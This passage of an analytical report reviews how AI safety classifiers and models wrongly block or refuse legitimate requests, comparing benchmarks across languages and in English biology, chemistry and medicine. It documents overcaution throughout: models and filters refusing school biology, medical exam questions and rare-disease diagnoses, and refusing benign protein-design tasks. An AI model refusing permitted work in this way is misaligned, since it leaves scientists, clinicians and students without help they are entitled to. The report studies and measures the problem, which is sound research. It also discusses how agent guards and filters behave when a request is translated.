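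Comparing error rates across languages takes more texts than many benchmarks provide. If the error rate is 10% in the other languages, about 200 texts per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. Each rate being compared needs its own sample of this size. A study that measured false positives and false negatives in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity across ten languages would therefore need 12,000 texts to detect 10-point differences and 48,000 to detect 5-point differences.

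The permutation test shows that chance can explain the guards' apparent gaps in false positives. Qwen3Guard-8B's rates span 11.2 points across languages, against 11.6 expected by chance. PolyGuard's span 12.3 points, against 12.6 expected. The small Qwen3Guard does show a wide gap, but it comes entirely from the low rate in romanised Hindi. Without Hindi, its rates span 9.9 points, against 11.6 expected. The toxicity classifier's gap of 22.6 points is real, since chance would give about 10.

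The expected gaps are this large because many of the sentences share a template. HateCheck fills each template with the names of different groups, so a classifier that misjudges one sentence usually misjudges others from the same template. Sabadin and colleagues therefore moved whole templates together when they shuffled the outcomes. If they had treated the sentences as independent, the formula would have predicted a chance gap of only about 7 points for Qwen3Guard-8B, and a tester could have mistaken a gap of 11.2 points for a real difference. The same caution applies to any benchmark that generates many prompts from a few patterns.

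Sabadin and colleagues report that PolyGuard silences Arabic speakers most, by wrongly flagging their text, and protects them least, by missing hate. The gaps between languages in missed hate are well beyond chance for both PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B, even when Hindi is left out. But the claim about silencing rests on PolyGuard's 69.0% false-positive rate for Arabic, and the overall spread of false-positive rates across languages is no wider than chance would produce. The Wilson intervals for Arabic and English don't overlap, which suggests a real difference, but they treat each sentence as independent. PolyGuard may well have more false positives in Arabic than in English, but the test of the overall spread doesn't establish that.

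All three authors run or advise a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, so they have an interest in showing that existing classifiers perform poorly. Their finding that the newer guards show no reliable gap in false positives is somewhat more credible because it runs against that interest.

### What a combined score leaves out

Other recent multilingual tests mostly report F1 for each language. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of hazardous texts that a classifier catches. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is useful for ranking classifiers, but it can't be turned back into a false-positive rate. For a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts:

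F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall + false-positive rate)

An F1 of 0.90 could come from a classifier that catches 82% of harmful texts and flags no harmless ones, or from one that catches every harmful text but also flags 22% of harmless ones, which a scientist using it would notice at once.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built a benchmark of this kind for 13 language settings, counting French and Canadian French separately. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in the original languages and had language models write queries that break or respect each rule. The "seed" queries are fairly direct, while the "refined" ones use professional or bureaucratic wording. The harmless refined queries mention a forbidden practice for a permitted purpose, such as research or compliance. The refined queries are closer to how a professional might write than those in the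 other general safety tests covered here.

The benchmark gives false-positive rates for each classifier, but only for all the languages together:

| Classifier | Seed: harmless flagged | Seed: harmful missed | Refined: harmless flagged | Refined: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3% | 66% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6% | 56% | 0% | 96% |
| PolyGuard | 22% | 33% | 2% | 79% |
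| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 27% | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 6% | 1% | 19% | 3% |

Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, and Qwen3Guard-8B hardly ever flag a refined query, harmful or harmless. As in the Hindi result, their false-positive rates are near zero because they flag so little of the text. A smaller version of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, flags about 45% of the refined queries, whether they are harmful or not. Zhao and colleagues highlight a low false-positive rate as a strength only for classifiers that catch at least half of the harmful texts.

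The researchers who ran this comparison also built BabelGuard, which had two advantages. Its training data included other queries built from the same rules, and it was one of only two classifiers given the relevant rule with each query. The other was gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly released OpenAI classifier that reads a written policy before judging a text. Even so, BabelGuard caught nearly all the harmful refined queries at a false-positive rate of 19%. Some of those flags may be defensible, because language models assigned the labels, and individual human judgements matched them 82.8% of the time in a sample of refined queries.

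Only BabelGuard has scores by language, and only as F1. On refined queries, they range from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with Arabic at 0.90 and Turkish and English both at 0.92. The French score is consistent with any false-positive rate from 0% to 27%. The queries also differ by country because each language has its own regulations. The Chinese set draws on 157 rules and the Turkish set on 10. Canadian French scores 0.90, so a different set of rules in largely the same language accounts for 2 points of the 5-point range. The small remaining differences can't be attributed to language.

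Classifiers with similar F1 scores can differ widely in false positives on difficult prompts. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) compares a chip company's own 4-billion-parameter guard with a Qwen3Guard of the same size. The company's guard has an F1 of 88.9 out of 100 for detecting harmful English prompts, and Qwen3Guard has 89.9. On a thousand harmless prompts chosen to sound toxic, the company's guard flags 7.2% and Qwen3Guard flags 82.2%.

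Manohararajah and Thangarasa also report F1 scores for prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Qwen3Guard scores between 86.8 and 89.9 in all five. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scores between 50.2 and 61.0, compared with 75.8 in English, although the English benchmarks differ from the others. This apparently severe language gap probably comes mostly from missed harmful prompts rather than false positives, since Llama Guard 4 flags 4% of harmless seed queries in BabelSafe and misses 70% of harmful ones.

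Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) cover languages that the other benchmarks leave out. In *IndicGuard*, they trained a classifier on safety data in English and ten South Asian languages, most of it translated with Google's software. The classifier's F1 on prompts is only slightly higher in English (0.891) than in the other ten languages, which average 0.879 and range from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.887 in Hindi. The results are worse in six languages absent from its training data. It judges 83.8% of Nepali prompts correctly but only 75.2% of Konkani ones. The published scores don't show how many of the Konkani errors are false positives.

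Bramhecha and colleagues argue that false positives are under control because the classifier scores almost equally well on prompts and on answers. That doesn't follow, since a classifier could flag too many of both. Their stronger evidence is a 0.00% false-positive rate on XSTest, an English collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process) along with truly unsafe ones. But the other published figures contradict it. If the classifier flagged no safe prompts, its overall flag rate would be the share of unsafe prompts in the test multiplied by the rate at which it flagged them:

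58.44% = share of unsafe prompts × 58.57%

The published percentages all fit a count of 449 unsafe prompts and one safe one, which would make 99.8% of the prompts unsafe. The standard XSTest has 450 prompts, 250 of them safe, which suggests that an error in the evaluation labelled nearly everything unsafe. The single safe prompt was not flagged, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 79% for the false-positive rate. If the 450 prompts were the standard ones, the classifier flagged 263 of them, of which at most 200 were unsafe. It would then have flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe prompts, a false-positive rate of 25% or more.

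OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a multilingual test in which the model answered exam questions, professionally translated into 14 languages, as a chatbot would. With the most reasoning allowed, the smaller version answered 81.9% correctly in Spanish, 79.4% in Hindi, 63.5% in Swahili and 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies text under a policy. Still, a classifier that struggles with exam questions in Yoruba is unlikely to judge Yoruba prompts as well as Spanish ones. It might flag too many Yoruba prompts or too few, since the Hindi results above show that poor understanding can lower the false-positive rate as easily as raise it.

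### Model refusals in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. The cards include over-refusal tests, which measure the share of harmless requests that go unanswered. These rates are not the false-positive rates of Anthropic's classifiers, although the two are easy to confuse.

Whether a card's figures include the classifiers depends on the model and the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't make clear whether real-time classifiers were running when the company sent the harmless requests. It states that, unless it specifies otherwise, its evaluations use the final model and "include safeguards", which suggests that the classifiers were on. But the previous sentence contrasts the final model with a "helpful-only" version that lacks any safeguards, so the word may refer only to the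 training that teaches the model to refuse. The card lists real-time classifiers separately, among the protections against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable is Mythos with classifiers added, so the results cover the model's own refusals but not blocks by Fable's classifiers. Anthropic warns in the same card that these classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. They cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

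Some tests explicitly exclude the classifiers. In Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026), a set of summaries of its system cards, the tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 as an agent measure the model without the extra safeguards in the company's products, unless a test's description notes otherwise. One of these tests ran 61 permitted but sensitive security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, ten times each. Haiku 5.5 helped in 98.9% of the runs, up from 88.7% for its predecessor. In a separate test of election questions, it refused one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%).

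Very low refusal rates like these make it harder to compare languages. For one refusal in 300 requests, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.9%. If the company divided those 300 requests evenly among seven languages, each would have about 43, and the single refusal would give one language a rate of 2.3% and the other six a rate of zero. The language with the highest rate could easily change the next time someone ran the test.

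A low refusal rate in Korean, for example, wouldn't show that a Korean biologist can work without interruption, because a classifier that handles Korean less well than the main model may still block the answer.

### Which languages show a gap

The classifiers disagree on which languages have more false positives than English, but they agree on several that do not. Neither Qwen3Guard-8B nor PolyGuard shows a reliable gap for the major Western European languages or Chinese, and HaloGuard, tested on translations of the same prompts, does no worse in its European and East Asian groups than in English. These results don't rule out small gaps. In the hate-speech test, chance alone would produce a spread of about 12 points, so the test could easily have missed a true difference of 5 points.

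The evidence for Japanese and Korean is weaker. HaloGuard's developers report them only in an average with Chinese, where a high rate in one language could offset a low rate in another. In Arabic, HaloGuard's false-positive rate matches its English rate, and PolyGuard's higher rate could be due to chance. The established problem in Arabic is that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B miss much more hateful content than they do in English.

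HaloGuard's gaps of more than 40 points in Hindi and Thai are far too large to be due to chance. On a benchmark with 100 safe prompts in each of 17 languages, chance alone would produce a gap of around 15 points at the smaller model's average false-positive rate of about 24%.

Hindi is the one language where results from different classifiers seem to conflict, since HaloGuard flags it more often than English and the three guards that Sabadin and colleagues tested flag it less often. But Sabadin and colleagues used Hindi written in Latin letters. If HaloGuard has learned to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of hazard, as its developers suspect, Latin-script Hindi wouldn't trigger that error. A Hindi speaker could then be blocked too often when typing in Devanagari and protected too little when typing in Latin letters, depending on the classifier. Running one classifier on the same Hindi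 sentences in both scripts would be a simple way to check this.

The evidence for Thai comes only from HaloGuard and its successor, both made by the same developer. The gap in these classifiers shows that false positives happen, but not that Thai speakers face them with other companies' systems.

There are almost no false-positive measurements for the languages with the least training data, where a gap seems most likely. None of the eleven languages in the hate-speech test is low-resource, and BabelSafe includes no languages from Africa or South Asia. For Konkani, Swahili and Yoruba, the available scores show only that models understand these languages less well. A classifier with weaker understanding may flag more legitimate text or miss more hazardous text, and the tests so far contain examples of both.

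## Blocked biology, chemistry and medicine in English

Biologists who write in English also run into false positives, and the English false-positive rate is the baseline for measuring any language gap. During 2026 that rate varied greatly by model, type of task and month. Anthropic chose to make it high for Claude Fable 5 at launch.

### The Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its safeguards handed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost all biology queries, which Anthropic later said was intentional. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic didn't yet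 have a classifier precise enough to separate such uses from ordinary biology, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It therefore added a wide safety margin, blocking requests that were very likely harmless.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test of the launch classifier, shows roughly how wide that margin was. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

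| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered all 120 questions. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons flagged only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, so the 9 out of 15 blocked here reflect a much broader rule. The tester also concludes that the classifier blocks school biology more than virology, but with so few questions, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

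When the block rate in English is 100%, no other language can have a higher one. If someone had translated the 15 school biology questions into Swahili in June, any difference would have been a lower block rate in Swahili. A useful comparison between languages needs an English rate well below 100%.

Users complained in the weeks after the launch. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports of harmless requests tripping the safeguards and of sessions stopping partway through a task. On August 7, Anthropic announced a revised classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to spell out benign uses, taken comments from internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework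 should now mostly get through, and clinicians should get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% is a relative figure, and Anthropic didn't publish the rates behind it. If nearly all biology queries fell back at launch and people kept asking the same kinds of question, roughly one in seven would still fall back after the update. These would be spread unevenly, so a student might go from constant interruptions to almost none while a virologist noticed no change.

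Anthropic also didn't publish the change in the miss rate, so the drop in fallbacks could reflect a more accurate classifier or only a more lenient one. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no rate. It also doesn't break the drop down by language. The new rules describe benign uses in detail, but how well the classifier applies them to a question in Vietnamese depends on its training data, which Anthropic hasn't described.

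Later releases changed little for biologists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, repeats the 85% figure but defines it more narrowly, as the drop in how often benign requests about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards. Queries about life-science research and development still went to Anthropic's Opus models, except for vetted professionals in an access programme. The new improvement was in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool, partly because the company now allowed searches for software vulnerabilities. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November version, still warns that Opus models will answer many biology queries, and gives no new false-positive figure for biology.

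### Medical exams and rare diseases

The most detailed outside measurement of the launch classifier is from July. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same questions from eight benchmarks, four of them text and four with images. They scored every answer against a fixed key, with no language model as judge, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. They counted a response as a refusal if it carried the provider's refusal code or matched a list of stock refusal phrases.

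| Text benchmark | Questions | Fable 5 refused | Highest rate among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist board exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.0% |

Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made Fable 5 look worse at medicine than its predecessors. It got 79.7% of all MedQA questions right, and 96.6% of those it answered. The second figure isn't strictly comparable with the other models' scores of 94% to 96%, which also cover the questions that Fable 5 refused. The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly.

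Most of the questions Fable 5 refused were about basic science. In MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which tests preclinical subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, compared with 45.1% of the answered questions. These percentages imply that Fable 5 refused about 205 of the 679 Step 1 questions (30%) but only about 17 of the 594 later, more clinical ones (3%). It was therefore far more likely to refuse a question about how a drug works at its receptor than one about which drug to prescribe. One of the image benchmarks shows a similar split.

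Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't reconcile this with Anthropic's description of a classifier aimed at dual-use content, or with its report that under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. Anthropic's August statement explains most of the discrepancy by confirming that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology. The 5% figure covers all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology.

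They also found no sign of a fallback. In all 1,945 refusals across the eight benchmarks, the response named Fable 5 as the model, so they conclude that the advertised handover to Opus 4.8 wasn't happening. A simpler explanation is the way they connected to the model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch, Fable 5 could be set either to refuse a flagged prompt or to hand it over, and according to the product page for Fable 5.2, programmers must configure the fallback themselves. A researcher running a script may therefore get no answer to a prompt that would get a weaker answer in the chat application.

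Most of these refusals look like classifier blocks rather than model refusals. Of the 305 refused MedXpertQA questions, 266 received no text, as expected if a classifier stopped the answer before it began. The responses to the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which fits an output classifier cutting the answer off partway. This can't be confirmed from the logs, because they don't include the field in which Anthropic identifies the classifier responsible.

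#### The RareBench figures

Each RareBench case lists a patient's symptoms and signs, and the model has to name the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues sent those 1,115 cases again with a plainer prompt that didn't describe the model as a decision-support system assisting a specialist, to test whether the wording had caused the refusals. Fable 5 answered 104 and refused the other 1,011.

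The paper attributes the refusals mainly to the type of disease, citing different refusal rates for the four collections that make up RareBench:

| Collection | Cases | Reported refusal rate | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 |
| Total | 1,115 | | 1,011 |

These refusal rates by disease must come from the reworded prompt, though the paper presents them as rates under the original one. The cases add up to 1,115, the number Fable 5 refused in the original run, and the refusals add up to 1,011, the number it still refused after the rewording.

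The correction changes how far wording can be ruled out as a cause. The paper mostly rules it out because the plainer prompt rescued only 9.3% of cases overall, but that prompt rescued 42 of the 82 HMS cases and only 2 of the 624 in RAMEDIS. The rescued HMS cases were almost all autoimmune and rheumatic diseases of adults, while the refused RAMEDIS cases that the team reviewed were mostly severe metabolic disorders of infancy. So wording mattered far more for some diseases than for others. Some of the rescues may also be ordinary variation between runs, since the model received each prompt only once. Fable 5 answered the prompts for two of three patients with Marfan syndrome and refused the third.

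The paper also dismisses the possibility that Fable 5 refused cases about disease mechanisms more often than cases about symptoms, because the rates were 100% and 99.4%. But Fable 5 refused all but seven cases in the original run, so that comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The plainer prompt would give a better test.

All these rates are for the classifier that Anthropic replaced in August. If the 85% cut held for MedQA, the refusal rate there would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6%, still several times that of the other models. The effect on RareBench is harder to predict because the update was meant to stop blocking clinical tasks such as diagnosis, but the infant metabolic disorders are close to the biochemistry that the launch classifier blocked most.

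### Legitimate research and hidden hazards

Exam questions do not represent laboratory work well. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 107 research tasks written by 14 specialists, most with data files attached. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research. In one, the user wants peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. The other 46, the "Red-Team" tasks, contain a hidden hazard. In one, the user wants to produce a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and only examining the sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

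Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI received each task three times. Most ran in two harnesses (the software through which a model opens files and uses tools), which made 16 configurations. Fable 5 was not tested. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every configuration refused the legitimate tasks more often. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both.

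Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had read the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model declined another 4%. The filter screens the wording of a request, and a request about an antivenom project contains more alarming words than one to purify "protein002".

These results show that the filters respond to surface wording, but they don't show that legitimate biology is generally more likely to be stopped than dangerous biology. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words and chose legitimate ones that often contained them. The same filters would do much better against an attacker who asks openly. Wintermute and colleagues also cite the close correlation between the two refusal rates across configurations (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match) as evidence of a single trigger in the wording. The correlation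 is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the 16 configurations are Anthropic's, and a generally strict provider will have high refusal rates on both kinds of task whatever triggers its filter.

They then asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. Wintermute and colleagues see promise in letting models reason about the biology. But in one harness GPT-5.5, on its own judgement, also rejected 20% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 4% when asked to do the work. Asking a model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to reject both kinds of task. The scores may understate the benefit, because a correct rejection also had to name the right kind of risk and the filters left few runs to judge.

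### Why refusal rates misrank models

A model that refuses 95% of a set of biology prompts may be very good at spotting danger, or it may refuse almost anything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) can distinguish these cases using 47 sets of three prompts. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The prompts in one set ask for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human receptor, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. Each set has a "benign", a "borderline" and a "dual-use" prompt, classified according to official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins.

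They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models five times each and had three other language models classify the responses. To measure how well a model distinguishes the levels, they used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

If the dual-use prompts count as hazardous, this score equals 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the miss rate. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing, and 1 if it makes no errors. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 15 prompts, all of which are requests for help with harm with no legitimate purpose given.

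| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | J | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96% |
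| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

The overall refusal rate counts false positives along with correct refusals, so a model can rank as more cautious by making more mistakes. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refuses requests about a human receptor and a bacterial toxin at almost the same rate. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

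J has its own weakness because it depends on which prompts are treated as hazardous. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, and a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of a treatment. A toxicologist would call many refusals of these prompts false positives, but J counts them as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro does badly on J because it helps with most dual-use research, yet it refuses 96% of the openly harmful requests. If those requests replaced the dual-use prompts, its J would be 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.7 do poorly either way because of their false positives. J also weights a false positive and a miss equally, which few people would accept for a biological weapon.

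Opus 4.7 refused three-quarters of the benign prompts, up from a third for versions 4.5 and 4.6. Of the 23 prompts it newly refused, 21 were benign. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, not a safety improvement. However, their benchmark couldn't have shown an improvement on dual-use prompts, because the earlier versions already refused all of them. The benchmark also doesn't test resistance to jailbreaks.

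Across the whole benchmark, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though with so few models the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 78. The cause may be a filter outside the models themselves. That would help explain why the stated reason was a safety policy in 99.8% of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, and why refusals of borderline and dual-use prompts persisted when the team changed the instructions around the question.

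Refusals depended on the requested task as well as the target. On harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Translations of such prompts used to test for a language gap therefore need to preserve the verb's meaning. If "design an enzyme" becomes "study an enzyme" in Thai, the Thai version may pass more often because the task changed, regardless of the language.

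### Refusing more hazards without refusing more biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *BioTIER*, that false positives are not an unavoidable result of caution, although the results for Opus 4.7 might suggest they are. They tested 52 models ten times on each of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. Of these prompts, 249 concern the knowledge most useful for a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens. Another 149 are about dual-use research, which they think models should refuse to discuss with the general public but not with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many deliberately touch on virology, biosafety or the history of bioweapons.

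The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic models, with Sonnet 4.6 refusing 23.7% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refusing 21.3%. For both models, most of these refusals were boundary false positives, in the themes closest to real hazards.

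Four models were retested in July, some weeks after their first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its false positive rate, measured on harmless prompts, changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. The model itself produced all the refusals in the first run, but a filter outside the model produced nearly all of them in the second, so Google had apparently switched on or tightened a filter between the runs.

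Results for Anthropic's much stricter models support the same conclusion. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 refused nearly the same share of hazardous prompts (95.5% and 94.9%), but Opus 4.8 wrongly refused only 10.6% to 13.7% of the harmless ones, roughly half as many as Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the hazardous prompts, and its refusal rate for harmless prompts was in the same range as that of Opus 4.8. The comparison also supports the finding of Weidener and colleagues that Opus 4.7 was unusually indiscriminate in its refusals.

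So stricter refusal need not mean more false positives, at least by this measure. But the measure favours that result in two ways. The harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so the two are easier to tell apart than an antivenom project and a disguised toxin. Refusals of the 149 dual-use prompts also count as correct, so a virologist who is refused help with growing or counting a virus isn't recorded as a false positive. Google's filter may have hindered such researchers considerably. Marshall and colleagues do show that a developer can keep general biology available while blocking hazards, which Anthropic also set out to do for Fable 5 in August.

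### One model, several English rates

These benchmarks cover some of the same models, and a model's refusal rate can differ greatly from one benchmark to another. The table gives the share of harmless English prompts that each model refused.

| Model | BioTIER: questions about biology | RefusalBench: design tasks on human proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
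| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% or less | 3.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the kind of request probably explains most of the difference. A filter may allow a question about what a protein does but block a request for a protocol to design one. GPT-5.5's combined rate of 44% on the Routine tasks of Wintermute and colleagues, which are also practical work, fits that explanation.

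Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. Marshall and colleagues found that it refused fewer than 30% of even the hazardous prompts, so it almost certainly doesn't refuse biology in general. Either it is especially prone to refusing protein design, or the two teams used services with different filters. Many companies host open-weight models like Kimi, and a scientist in another country may well be using a different host.

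No single English rate can therefore be the baseline for every comparison. A tester has to use parallel texts and send both versions to the same model, by the same route and at about the same time. A study that tested Fable 5 in English in July and in Korean in September would compare two different classifiers.

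## Scientific and technical text in other languages

Nobody appears to have published a test of a safety classifier on the same scientific texts in several languages. Studies that compare languages use general safety prompts, and studies of biology, chemistry and medicine use English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and of advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English. The brief cites evidence that safeguards weaken in other languages, but notes that the model, the classifiers around it, or both could be at fault. It mostly covers attackers who get hazardous requests through, not scientists whose legitimate requests are blocked.

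### The nearest evidence

*HealMed* (2026), the closest match in subject matter, contains 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. The team also counted how often four models explicitly declined an open-ended question, with 400 answers per model in each language. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash declined at most one question in any language. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined none in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu.

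GPT-4o shows a real but small language gap in medicine, measured in refusals by the model rather than flags from a classifier. It may also have declined some questions because it couldn't follow them. Across the 14 models that answered HealMed's multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. It was only 5.9 points lower in Thai, about the same drop as in Japanese and Chinese. HaloGuard's very high false-positive rate in Thai is therefore unlikely to reflect a difficulty that all language models have with Thai. The refusal count includes no Claude model, although Anthropic's models usually refused the most biology in English.

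In the Norwegian study *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), every model refused two requests to translate an excerpt from a medical report into Norwegian when the prompt was in Norwegian. This may not be evidence of a gap between languages, because the models had nothing left to translate if the excerpt was put into Norwegian along with the rest of the prompt.

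The best evidence on classifiers comes from non-scientific tasks. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request, the history so far and the proposed action, and decides whether to block it. The test used 1,220 labelled steps, 868 of them safe, from simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request and left the rest in English. The table shows how much the false-positive rate changed for six of the guards, in percentage points.

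| Guard | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | +0.1 | +4.7 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent (7B) | −5.4 | −7.6 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |

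Translating just one short field made some guards block more safe steps and others fewer. Some small guards also missed more attacks. For example, Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate was 7.4 points lower when the request was in Amharic. Rewording the requests in English changed verdicts less than translating them did, so language seems to matter more than word choice.

The exact figures are less certain than they appear because the 1,220 steps come from only 58 different instructions, and a few long instructions account for most of the changes. For one Turkish instruction, the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. The published uncertainty ranges are based on resampling whole task runs, not instructions, so they are probably too narrow.

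Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdict on each step stayed the same even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request. A guard that doesn't use the request can't misread it in Turkish, but it also can't take into account the user's purpose, which may be the only difference between a legitimate request and a hazardous one in dual-use science.

### Anthropic's multilingual scores

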